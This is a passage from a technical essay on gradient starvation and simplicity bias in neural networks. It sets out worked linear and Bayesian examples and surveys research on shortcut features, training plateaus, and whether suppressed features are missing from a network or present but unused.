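With a positive ridge penalty, the linearised loss is strictly convex and has exactly one minimum. Every method that reaches this minimum finds the same weights, regardless of which features it learned first. The optimum in the definition of starvation therefore does not depend on the order of learning.

Pezeshki and colleagues do not go on to draw a Bayesian conclusion, but one follows in two lines. Suppose that, before seeing any labels, we give the weight changes a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. Multiplying the prior by the probability that the model gives to the correct labels yields the posterior density

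$$p(\theta\mid\text{data}) \;\propto\; \prod_i \frac{1}{1+e^{-m_i}} \times e^{-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2}$$

The negative logarithm of the right-hand side is the ridge-regularised loss $L(\theta)$, so the weights that minimise the loss are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the weights with the highest posterior density. The general correspondence is standard, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) use it in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* to treat ordinary training with weight decay as MAP estimation.

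So Theorem 2 applies equally to a Bayesian point estimate, the peak of the posterior. Finding that peak by exhaustive search, without gradient descent, would give the same lowered response to feature 2. The theorem therefore can't be evidence that starvation during training, rather than a Bayesian preference, explains why networks neglect features.

At the optimum, the penalty pulls every weight towards its starting value, and only the remaining error signals hold it away. A strong feature reduces those error signals, so the weight on the weak feature ends up closer to its starting value. This is the mechanism from the previous calculations, but here it comes from the balance between the penalty and the error signals at the end of training, and does not depend on which feature was learned first.

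Two details limit the equivalence. First, the prior is centred on the network's random starting weights, because $\theta$ measures changes from them, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls towards zero. A different random start also gives a different $\phi$, and so a different problem with its own optimum. Second, if $\lambda = 0$ and the model can classify every example correctly, the finite optimum that the definition requires does not exist, and the weights keep growing, as in the earlier worked example.

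### A ridge example

Suppose there is a single label-signed example, $x = (a, 1)$, with a ridge penalty of 0.01 and both weights starting at zero. "Feature 1" and "feature 2" again mean the two input coordinates. In the theory's narrower sense, one example has only one feature, the direction $(a, 1)$, so this is not an instance of Theorem 2, but it shows the same kind of suppression in the coordinates a person would care about.

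Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$w_1 = \frac{a}{\lambda(1+e^m)}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1}{\lambda(1+e^m)}, \qquad m = aw_1+w_2$$

The weight on feature 2 is simply 100 times the error signal that remains. Combining the three equations gives $m(1+e^m) = 100(a^2+1)$, which a calculator can solve:

| Strength of feature 1 ($a$) | Total margin | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Confidence on feature 2 alone |
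|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (absent) | 3.36 | 0 | 3.36 | 97% |
| 1 | 3.91 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 88% |
| 2 | 4.67 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 72% |
| 3 | 5.25 | 1.57 | 0.52 | 63% |

Feature 2 is the same in every row and always predicts the correct label. Its weight still falls from 1.96 to 0.52 as feature 1 grows from equally strong to three times as strong. At $a = 3$, feature 2 supplies a tenth of the total margin, the same share as under gradient flow without a penalty, because gradient flow starting from zero moves the weights only along $(3,1)$ and the MAP estimate lies on the same line.

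The order in which features are learned doesn't affect the optimum, but it can greatly affect a network that stops training well short of it. Suppose the model has already learned feature 2, so that training starts at $w = (0, 5)$ instead of zero. The data move the weights only along $(3,1)$, so only the penalty acts on the part of the starting weights perpendicular to that direction. That part shrinks in proportion to $e^{-0.01t}$. After 500 units of time, less than 1% of it remains, and the model is close to the weights in the last row of the table. But at time 10.3, when the earlier model trained from zero had reached 99% confidence, about 90% of it would remain.

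### What a full posterior adds

A MAP estimate is the highest point of the posterior and gives no other information about its shape. At $a = 3$, the example constrains only the sum $3w_1 + w_2$. The weights $(1.57, 0.52)$, $(1.75, 0)$ and $(0, 5.25)$ all give a margin of 5.25, so the label doesn't determine how much each feature contributes. The MAP estimate is the shortest of these weight vectors because the penalty is on squared length, while the full posterior retains the uncertainty about how to divide the weight between the features.

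In this example, the prior for each weight has a standard deviation of 10. The posterior is the same as the prior in the direction $(1,-3)$, along which the margin does not change. The weight on feature 1 is positive in about 90% of samples from the posterior. The weight on feature 2 has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 9.7, and is positive in only about 60% of samples. In the other 40%, it has the wrong sign and feature 1 compensates.

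We can also average the predictions of all these draws, which is what a full Bayesian treatment recommends. Shown feature 2 alone, the average gives the correct class the following probabilities:

| Strength of feature 1 ($a$) | MAP estimate | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (absent) | 97% | 92% |
| 1 | 88% | 74% |
| 2 | 72% | 64% |
| 3 | 63% | 60% |

Feature 2 loses influence in both columns, and the second involves no optimisation. When feature 1 is absent, the label is good evidence that feature 2 matters. When feature 1 is strong, it could also explain the label, so the label is weaker evidence that feature 2 matters.

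At $a = 3$ the two methods give almost the same answer for different reasons. The MAP model is 63% confident because its weight on feature 2 is small. About five in six draws from the posterior give one class or the other a probability above 90%, but they differ on which class, so the average over all draws is 60%.

Izmailov and colleagues show that this difference can matter in real networks. In their simplest case, a pixel is black (value zero) in every training image, as in the corners of the MNIST handwritten digits, so the weights attached to it have no effect on the training predictions. They prove that if the prior treats such a weight as independent of the others, its posterior is identical to its prior, while the MAP estimate sets it to the prior's most probable value, which is zero for the usual Gaussian. If noise later makes the pixel nonzero, it has no effect on the MAP network's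 output, but each network sampled from the posterior multiplies it by a random weight.

They extend the argument to any linear dependency among the inputs. The example $(3,1)$ contains one, because feature 1 is always three times feature 2. They also report that averaging over a close approximation to the posterior was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP network on standard CIFAR-10 test photographs, but on heavily pixelated versions it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the MAP network.

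A Bayesian account of starvation therefore has to specify whether it means the point estimate or the full posterior.

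## Is the suppression permanent or only slow?

With a ridge penalty, the suppression is permanent, because training converges to a finite optimum where the weak feature has a reduced weight. Without a penalty, cross-entropy always leaves some error signal, so the weak feature can in principle catch up. Whether it catches up depends on the kind of network and on whether any training examples contradict the early feature.

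### Linear models drift very slowly

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2018) analyses linear models trained with cross-entropy and no penalty on separable data, where some linear boundary classifies every training example correctly. The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* extends this result to linear networks of any depth, provided the loss falls off quickly enough at large margins, as cross-entropy does.

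The convergence is only logarithmic in time. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, its margin grows roughly as $\log t$, while the components that early training added to the weights in other directions stay about the same size. The share of the weights that points the wrong way therefore shrinks only as $1/\log t$, although the loss falls roughly as $1/t$.

In the $(3,1)$ example, the maximum-margin direction is also $(3,1)$, so feature 2 always contributes a tenth of the margin, and the suppression of its share is permanent. Its absolute contribution still grows without limit, so suppression only slows the rise in the model's confidence on inputs that contain feature 2 alone.

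The slow drift also preserves the influence of a weak feature that the model happened to learn first. Suppose the same model starts at $w = (0, 5)$, as before, but with no penalty to shrink $(-1.5, 4.5)$, the part of these weights perpendicular to $(3,1)$. Feature 2 supplies the whole margin at first, and its share then falls towards a tenth. It reaches a fifth only when the total margin is 45, at about time $3.5 \times 10^{18}$. The order of learning stops mattering in the limit, but no real training run would last long enough to get there.

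Reliance on a shortcut can persist for the same reason, even when a perfect feature is available. Suppose every example has a reliable feature of strength 1 and a shortcut of strength 1. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of examples and contradicts it in the other 10%. After multiplying by the label, the examples are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The maximum-margin direction is $(1,0)$, which ignores the shortcut. These two vectors are perpendicular, so under gradient flow on the average loss each group's margin grows independently:

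$$m_{\text{agree}} + e^{m_{\text{agree}}} - 1 = 1.8t, \qquad m_{\text{contradict}} + e^{m_{\text{contradict}}} - 1 = 0.2t$$

Late in training, the two margins differ by about $\log 9 = 2.2$. The weight on the shortcut is half that difference, so it settles at 1.1 instead of returning to zero.

| Time | Weight on reliable feature | Weight on shortcut | Shortcut strength that would overturn the answer |
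|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4.03 | 1.14 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 1.10 | 12.1 |

The model classifies every training example correctly from the start. The last column shows how strong a misleading shortcut would have to be, relative to its strength in training, to make the model misclassify an example. Training ten thousand times longer, from time 100 to time 1,000,000, raises that threshold only from 3.5 to 12.1.

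### Plateaus near saddle points usually end

In these linear models, the gradient shrinks because the errors shrink. In a nonlinear network, the gradient can also vanish while the errors are still large. This happens at a saddle point, where the loss is flat to first order but still falls in at least one direction. Training slows near a saddle, so the loss curve shows a plateau.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains why networks pass near such points. When a network with one hidden unit is at its best solution, its gradient is zero. In many architectures, the gradient is still zero after adding more units whose weights are all zero. This point is usually a saddle, because the extra units could reduce the loss if their weights were not zero. In experiments with six kinds of network, training first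 approached a solution that a single unit could express, stayed on a plateau, and then moved on to a solution that needed two.

The plateaus end because small weights grow exponentially. In a two-layer linear network trained with squared loss, the weights along each direction initially grow as $e^{st}$, where $s$ measures how strongly that direction correlates with the target. Suppose the weights start at about 0.0001 and a second direction correlates half as strongly as the first. When the first direction reaches size 1, the second has reached only about 0.01. The second direction then has almost no effect on the network's output, but its weights keep growing.

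Gradient flow can't leave the exact versions of these states. Two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single unit. A unit with all its weights at zero can stay at zero throughout training. But random starting weights almost never meet these conditions exactly, so a network normally passes close to these states and then escapes.

### How long can one input dominate?

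*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) calculates how long this kind of delay lasts when a network receives two inputs, such as text and images. In the simplest case, each input passes through its own two linear layers, the network adds the results at the output, and training uses squared loss. If the weights start small, the network learns input A at time $t_A$ and input B only at a later time $t_B$. In between, it relies on A alone. The ratio of the two times is

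$$\frac{t_B}{t_A} = 1 + \frac{\|\Sigma_{yA}\| - \|\Sigma_{yB}\|}{\|\Sigma_{yB} - \Sigma_{yA}\Sigma_{AA}^{-1}\Sigma_{AB}\|}$$

Here $\Sigma_{yA}$ contains the average products of the target $y$ with input A, $\Sigma_{AB}$ contains the average products of A with B, and so on. The denominator is the correlation between B and the errors that remain after the network has fitted the target with A.

The formula follows from exponential growth. If the weights start at size $\epsilon$, branch A grows at the rate $\|\Sigma_{yA}\|$ and reaches size 1 at $t_A = \log(1/\epsilon)/\|\Sigma_{yA}\|$. By then branch B, growing at the rate $\|\Sigma_{yB}\|$, has covered a fraction $\|\Sigma_{yB}\|/\|\Sigma_{yA}\|$ of the logarithmic distance from $\epsilon$ to 1. It has to cover the rest at a new rate, which is the correlation in the formula's denominator. Dividing the extra time by $t_A$ gives the formula.

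To see how much of the delay comes from suppression, suppose the target is the sum of two scalars, A with variance 4 and B with variance 1, whose correlation is $\rho$. The formula becomes $1 + 3/(1-\rho^2)$. Without A, the network would learn B at time $(4+2\rho)/(1+2\rho)$, in the same units.

| Correlation between A and B | Time to learn B alongside A (in units of $t_A$) | Time to learn B alone (in units of $t_A$) |
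|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 152 | 2.0 |

When the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns B later than A, but no later than it would have without A. As the correlation rises, A explains more of what B could have, and the network learns B much more slowly alongside A, even though it would learn B alone faster.

The single-input phase becomes permanent if the two inputs are co-linear, so that A determines B exactly. The denominator is then zero, and the training errors provide no signal for learning B. The phase can also become permanent in an overparameterised network, which has more weights than the data can determine. People often stop training such a network early to prevent overfitting, possibly before it has learned B. The phase also lasts longer when the network combines its inputs at a deeper layer.

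### Inactive units and training that gets stuck

A network can also lose the ability to recover. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. If the starting weights are small enough, the units first rotate towards a few directions that depend on the data, while the network's output stays close to zero. This early alignment helps produce simple solutions.

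Some units end up with a negative input on every training example. They output zero on all of them, so they receive no gradient and their weights stop changing. With one hidden layer and fixed data, this is permanent under gradient flow. In a deeper network, changes in earlier layers might revive such a unit by altering its inputs.

Boursier and Flammarion also prove that training can get stuck permanently. Their dataset has three points, roughly at heights 1, 0 and 1 from left to right. Two hidden units are enough to fit all three. But with squared loss and small starting weights, gradient flow converges to the best-fitting straight line, at a height of about two thirds, however many hidden units the network has. Early alignment makes all the useful units behave like one. Fitting the middle point would require another unit that pulls the output down, but near the straight line, any small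 unit that does this increases the loss. In an experiment on a similar dataset, the network still output the straight line after two million steps.

Gradient starvation can't explain this failure, because the error signals are still large. The line misses the middle point by about two thirds and the outer points by about a third, but these errors push the line in opposite directions and cancel out. The theorem shows that a network can be permanently stuck with a simple solution while its errors remain large, but it concerns a tiny regression problem and doesn't establish how often the same thing happens in large classifiers.

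### When some examples contradict the early feature

If the early feature fits every training example, the error signal can become tiny everywhere. Examples that contradict the feature prevent this. Suppose a model relies entirely on a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. It minimizes cross-entropy by being 90% confident in the shortcut. Its error signal is then 0.1 on the examples that agree with the shortcut and 0.9 on those that contradict it. Multiplying each error by its group's share of the data gives 0.09 for both groups.

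For the shortcut's own weight, these two pushes cancel, and the shortcut stops growing. For a feature that points to the right label in both groups, they add up to 0.18. In general, if a share $q$ of the examples contradict the shortcut, the combined signal is $2q(1-q)$. It vanishes only when there are no contradicting examples. (Such examples also change the posterior, so a recovery doesn't by itself favour the starvation account.)

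*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case where the reliable feature is harder to compute than the shortcut. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called XOR that no linear function can compute. The third number is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction $q$ of examples, and the other numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and SGD trains it on fresh examples at every step.

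Their main theorem assumes that $q$ shrinks towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. The analysis covers about as many steps as such a network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut. By then the network gets almost every agreeing example right and almost every contradicting example wrong. The proof also distinguishes slow learning from suppression. At first both features grow by similar percentages per step, and the shortcut leads only because it gets a much larger initial push. Suppression begins later, once the shortcut has made the margins of the agreeing examples large. As those margins rise, the growth of the XOR feature shrinks exponentially.

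The theorem covers only a limited stretch of training, so it doesn't prove that the suppression is permanent. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with $d = 100$, the XOR feature remained heavily suppressed in the run they plotted with 10% contradicting examples. With a large enough share of contradicting examples, the weights on the shortcut first grew and then shrank, and several hidden units learned XOR around step 500, while others kept the shortcut.

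They could prove that XOR overtakes the shortcut only for a simplified model of a single hidden unit. The shortcut stops growing at a margin of $\gamma = \log\frac{1-q}{q}$, which is the 90% confidence of the earlier calculation when $q = 0.1$. If the unit's weight on XOR is then $w_0$, the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut after a time of about

$$\frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma}/w_0)}{2q(1-q)\,\gamma}$$

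With $w_0 = 0.001$, this is 18 for $q = 0.1$, 84 for $q = 0.01$ and 571 for $q = 0.001$, where a unit of time is one step divided by the learning rate. In this simplified model, even a very small share of contradicting examples eventually ends the suppression. The exception is a unit that starts with zero weight on XOR, which stays at zero because the weight grows in proportion to its current value.

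### Large gradients that don't free the network

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, tested whether small transformers stop using a shortcut when some training examples contradict it. Each input was a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label was whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. In the 16,384 training sequences, the shortcut agreed with the label 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, where 50% means it carries no information about the label.

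The models had one or two layers, with one or two attention heads in each. (A head is a component that chooses which parts of the input to read.) Chou and Hoang trained every version from 30 random starts for 15,000 passes through the data. They counted a run as successful if, at any check during training, it classified all 2,048 sequences in a test set where the shortcut was always wrong. These were the success rates with the weaker of two weight decay settings:

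| Model | 50% agreement | 70% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The two-layer models did better when the shortcut was more reliable. Chou and Hoang attribute this to shortcut saturation. Once a model has learned the shortcut, examples that agree with it have little loss and produce small gradients, so the contradicting examples dominate. They compared the average gradients from equal-sized sets of each kind at the end of training. At 90% agreement, the contradicting examples produced gradients about 9 to 17 times as large in three of the four designs. In the fourth, the two-layer, one-head models, the average ratio was 26.7, but a few extreme runs raised it, and the median was 12.1.

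The one-layer models also had large gradients from the contradicting examples, yet almost all of them stayed trapped. In the one-head version, the average gradient from the contradicting examples was 8.8 times as large as that from the agreeing examples, and the two pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Because the agreeing examples are nine times as numerous in the training data, the two groups' total gradients nearly cancel. At 70% agreement, cancellation would require a ratio of $0.7/0.3 = 2.33$, and the measured ratio was 2.37, which fits the same explanation. These models appear to have settled near a point where the overall gradient is close to zero, so a large gradient from the contradicting examples does not mean that learning is about to resume.

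In the linear calculation, the reliable feature always received a combined push of 0.18. The trapped transformers, by contrast, seem to have no small weight change that would help both groups. On a sample sequence, the one-head models gave about 99% of their attention to the largest number. The sum depends on all five numbers, but the neglected ones get almost no gradient through their attention scores, for the reason Zhao and Du give. In the terms used earlier, the error signal is large, but the gradient of the logit provides no useful direction for changing the weights.

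A lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the thirty one-layer, one-head models learned the correct rule at 50% agreement, while none did at 90%. But one of the thirty one-layer, two-head models did succeed at 90%, so "trapped" here means only that a model didn't escape within the experiment's 15,000 passes.

Saturation may not be the main reason the two-layer models escaped, either. Both the shortcut and the correct rule require a model to encode which numbers are odd. By the time the shortcut was strongest, the two-layer, two-head models at 90% agreement already encoded odd and even well, scoring 0.80 on a measure with a maximum of 0.87. At 50% agreement, the corresponding score was 0.29. Learning the shortcut may therefore have helped these models learn the correct rule. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational, and their experiments don't separate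 this possibility from the effect of larger gradients.

A second layer didn't help on every task. When the task was to find the sum's remainder after division by 3, and the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, the best one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer model in 27%. Some models also escaped the shortcut only temporarily. On the original task with 90% agreement and stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head models succeeded at some point, but 15 of those later fell back to near-shortcut performance.

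### Colour first, digits later

Image classifiers can also move away from an early shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to tell digits below 5 from the rest, using red and green images in which colour served as a shortcut. The networks learned colour quickly, and the digit category became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased reliance on colour, while training on smaller batches reduced it.

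Li and colleagues model this as an evolutionary game. Each training example is a player whose strategy is to train either the part of the network that detects colour or the part that detects the digit. A strategy succeeds when the update it favours agrees with the batch's average update and so lowers that example's loss. Successful strategies spread, and occasional random switches represent the noise in training. In the model, gradient descent on the full dataset favours the colour strategy in the long run, and SGD on small batches favours the digit strategy.

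The theory assumes squared loss and two separate subnetworks that already exist early in training. It can therefore describe how the balance between two available features shifts, but not whether learning one feature early prevents the network from building the other. The assumption about subnetworks matters because the trapped transformers failed to build the other feature.

### When is lock-in literally true?

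Lock-in is permanent if training reaches a state where the net push towards the other feature is exactly zero and small disturbances don't restart it. With squared or hinge loss, this can happen as soon as the early feature fits every example. With a weight penalty, it happens at the optimum, although a linear model reaches the same optimum whichever feature it learned first. In a nonlinear network, it also happens if the units that could carry the other feature are inactive on all the data, or if the network settles in a local minimum like the one in the three-point example. The same happens with collinear inputs, because once the network has fitted one, the other can't reduce the error further.

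A linear model trained with unpenalised cross-entropy on separable data never reaches such a state. The starved feature keeps gaining weight, though its share of the margin may stay small forever. A network on a plateau near a saddle will also normally escape if training lasts long enough. But training runs are finite, and if the delay outlasts the run, the finished model depends on the early feature as much as it would if the suppression were permanent.

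## Is the suppressed feature missing from the network or present and unused?

The cats-and-dogs experiment left open whether the brightness classifier contained an ear detector. If it did, an engineer might be able to use the detector by retraining only the network's last layer. Otherwise, the network would still have to learn to detect ears.

### Two tests that can disagree

To test whether a network relies on a feature, we change only that feature and check whether the output changes. For example, we could keep each picture's brightness and swap in the ears of an animal chosen at random. If the logits stay the same, the output doesn't depend on the ears.

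To test whether ear shape is present in the network, we use decoding: we freeze the weights, record one layer's activations for many pictures, and train a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to predict ear shape from those activations. The training pictures must pair brightness with the wrong ear shape as often as the right one, or the classifier could score well by using brightness.

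Suppose $b$ and $e$ stand for brightness and ears, each +1 if it suggests a dog and −1 if it suggests a cat. Three networks could all get every training picture right:

| Test | Ears outweighed: logit $5b+e$ | Ears unused: logit $5b$, but one hidden unit computes $e$ | Ears missing: logit $5b$, and no unit computes $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with random ears | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Change in logits with random ears | 2, in half the pictures | none | none |
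| Accuracy with neutral brightness ($b=0$) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Decoding ears from the hidden layer | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Accuracy with random ears is the same for all three, so a careful test of reliance also requires checking the logits. Even with the logits, only decoding can distinguish an unused detector from a missing one.

A network can also rely on a feature that a decoder fails to find. If the label is the XOR of two inputs, a linear decoder cannot reliably predict it from the raw inputs, even though the network's output depends only on that XOR. Conversely, a sufficiently powerful decoder could find ears in the raw pixels without any help from the network. A decoding score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score from an untrained network.

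### Networks that respond only to the simplest feature

Shah and colleagues used synthetic data to test which features networks rely on. Each feature is a single number. For a linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1. For a five-slab feature, the two classes alternate in five bands, so the best decision boundary needs four linear pieces. One dataset combined a linear feature with 49 five-slab features, and each of the 50 predicts the class perfectly.

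When the researchers randomised the linear feature, the networks ranked positive and negative examples no better than chance. When they randomised all 49 slab features at once, the ranking stayed perfect and the distribution of logits barely changed. This rules out the outweighed case in the table, at least on these data. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. A fully connected network relied only on the simple feature even when the data had 249 complex ones. Networks given one five-slab feature and many seven-slab features relied on the five-slab feature alone, so the simple feature doesn't have to be linear.

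The researchers also removed the linear feature and trained again with the same number of examples. The networks then learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. This is the comparison with and without a competitor that a test of suppression needs. It doesn't show that the error signal is responsible, though, because deleting the linear feature also removes the simple solution that a Bayesian would expect to win. (Training on the slab data without gradients is a better test of that.)

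The image version placed a handwritten MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied on the digit, and swapping the photographs had essentially no effect on their logits. One of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

On the dataset where the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, test accuracy was 94% to 95%, but training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%. The networks apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the slab features that would have explained them. So a network may not learn the starved feature even when some training examples contradict the early one.

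Shah and colleagues also proved a result for networks with one hidden layer, trained with hinge loss. One input is linear, another (the three-slab input) is 0 for one class and ±1 for the other, and the remaining $d-2$ are noise. After a number of steps that doesn't grow with $d$, the network makes almost no test errors. Its weights on the linear input are then roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab input, which have hardly moved from their random starting values. The network would be slow to start learning the slab input even without the linear one, because the gradients from +1 and −1 nearly cancel on a small weight if the two values are equally common. With hinge loss, training ends once the network has learned the linear input, before the slab weights have had time to grow.

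### The same behaviour with different insides

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of invariance into a definition. Choose a few directions in the input space. Let $P$ keep the part of an input that lies along them, and let $P_\perp$ keep the rest. A network has low-dimensional simplicity bias if

$$f(Px + P_\perp x') \approx f(x)$$

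for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, and if a separate model trained only on $P_\perp x$ reaches high accuracy. The network's output then hardly depends on most of the input, although that part would have been enough to do the task.

Their main theorem assumes that the features are independent of one another once we know the label. One of them, $x_1$, separates the classes linearly, with every example at least $\gamma \ge 1$ from zero. None of the others does, but together they can still classify every example with a nonlinear boundary. The network is infinitely wide and in the rich regime, which means that its hidden features can change during training. If gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss converges, then under some technical conditions it converges to a network whose hidden units read only $x_1$. For a positive example, the output of this limiting network works out to

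$$f(x) = \frac{\gamma x_1 + 1}{4\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}$$

once the weights are rescaled to a fixed size. No hidden unit gives any weight to the complex features, so they are missing from the hidden layer.

A second theorem covers the lazy (neural tangent kernel) regime. It applies to a narrower dataset with many complex features and a linear feature at least seven times as strong as each of them. The predicted class again depends only on the linear feature. But the hidden layer stays close to its random initial state, so a decoder could recover about as much from it as before training. The complex features are therefore present but unused, to the extent that a decoder could already recover them from the random hidden layer.

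Both theorems describe maximum-margin solutions, where "margin" means the smallest output margin for a fixed size of weights or function, not the distance from the data to the boundary. Like the 2021 theorem, they describe the endpoint of training, so they don't show that early learning of the linear feature caused the invariance.

Morwani and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real images. They froze a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a small network with one hidden layer on its 2,048 output features. One task used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. For the rich-regime network, replacing everything outside three directions with values from another picture lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.5%. For the lazy-regime network, replacing everything outside six directions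 lowered it from 90.5% to 89.7%. The first-layer weights collapsed towards a few directions in the rich regime but not in the lazy one.

The invariance was less complete than on the slab data. The replacement still changed the logits by about 25% in the rich regime and 37% in the lazy one. The frozen network still computed all 2,048 features, so the information the small network neglected was always in its input.

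### A few contradicting examples can be enough

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used images similar to those with the digits and photographs, and added a decoding test. The top half again showed a 0 or a 1. The bottom half, which always determined the label, showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. The networks started from random weights and trained for 500 passes through the data.

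When the top and bottom halves matched in every training image, the networks got 0% right in the worst of the four combinations of top and bottom, which agrees with Shah and colleagues. The researchers trained a decoder on the last convolutional layer, using images in which the two halves were unrelated. When 1% or 5% of the networks' training images had contradicted the top half, the decoder was almost as accurate as a network trained on the bottom half alone, even for cars and trucks. The earlier formula $2q(1-q)$ gives a combined signal of only about 0.02 for 1% of contradicting examples, which was evidently enough over 500 training passes.

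At 100%, the decoder still did well on the digits and the clothes. But a network that learns to tell a 0 from a 1 acquires detectors for edges and strokes, which may also help with other images. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the top halves alone and then decoded the bottom halves. The scores were 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for cars and trucks.

Only the digits scored clearly above this control, at 99%. For the clothes and for the cars and trucks, a network trained on the full images had about as much information about the bottom half as one trained without the bottom half. So the high score for clothes doesn't show that the network learned about clothes, and for cars and trucks the starved feature was largely missing. The paper's general conclusion, that networks often learn the features they don't rely on, holds much better when the early feature has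 exceptions.

A starved feature may also be partly present because it relies on some of the same representations as the feature learned earlier. In Chou and Hoang's transformers, for example, both rules needed a representation of whether a number is odd or even.

### What pretraining supplies

On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the bird features survived even without contradicting examples. They trained networks that had already learned from ImageNet, and tested them both on ordinary pictures and on birds against a plain grey background. The figures are accuracies for the worst group:

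| Training pictures whose background matched the bird | Ordinary test pictures | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5% on them. The network that scored 38.4% therefore had the bird features and used them, and they worked well when no background conflicted with them. Its logits on complete pictures were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the formula $5b+e$. When the researchers reversed the task to identifying the background, the bird became the feature that caused errors.

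This suggests a repair that takes little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the trained network but replaced its last layer with a new one, fitted on a small set of held-out pictures with equal numbers from every group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the celebrity hair-colour task. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps on pictures like those in the training set. The method also needs data with known groups, so someone has to know what the misleading feature is.

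However, last-layer retraining can't show when the network learned the useful features. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of a network that had been trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the whole network had first trained on Waterbirds. For a larger network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, the two figures were 94.0% and 94.3%.

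So the network learned most of its bird detection on Waterbirds during pretraining, before the background could starve it. The experiment shows that these features survive training with a misleading background, but not that a network would learn them with that background present. Networks of the same design trained from random weights were not competitive on Waterbirds, even after last-layer retraining. That comparison alone doesn't prove starvation, because the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds may be too few to learn bird features from scratch. The gap between random and pretrained starts was much smaller on the hair-colour task.

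Izmailov and colleagues also compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ordinary training. After last-layer retraining, ordinary training was slightly ahead, at 91.1% to 90.0%. Group DRO had mainly improved how the last layer weighted the features. Weight decay had a similar effect on the hair-colour task, where networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards.

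### What random weights already contain

A decoder can also recover a good deal about the input from an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with images of large letters built from copies of a smaller letter. A decoder identified the large letter and the small letter from the last convolutional layer with over 60% accuracy each, against 4.3% for guessing. On images of coloured, textured shapes, it identified the colour perfectly.

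They then trained networks on images in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. Colour dominated shape, and shape dominated texture, which matched the order of decodability before training. When colour and shape competed, shape became harder to decode from some layers than in the untrained network. When shape alone determined the label, training made it easier to decode, so evidently the network could learn shape and the presence of colour prevented it from doing so.

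Gradient starvation explains only part of this result. By itself, it would leave shape about as decodable as before training. Shape became less decodable than that, so training also removed information about it, probably because the weights that came to encode colour had previously encoded some information about shape. Features irrelevant to the label became less decodable in the same way.

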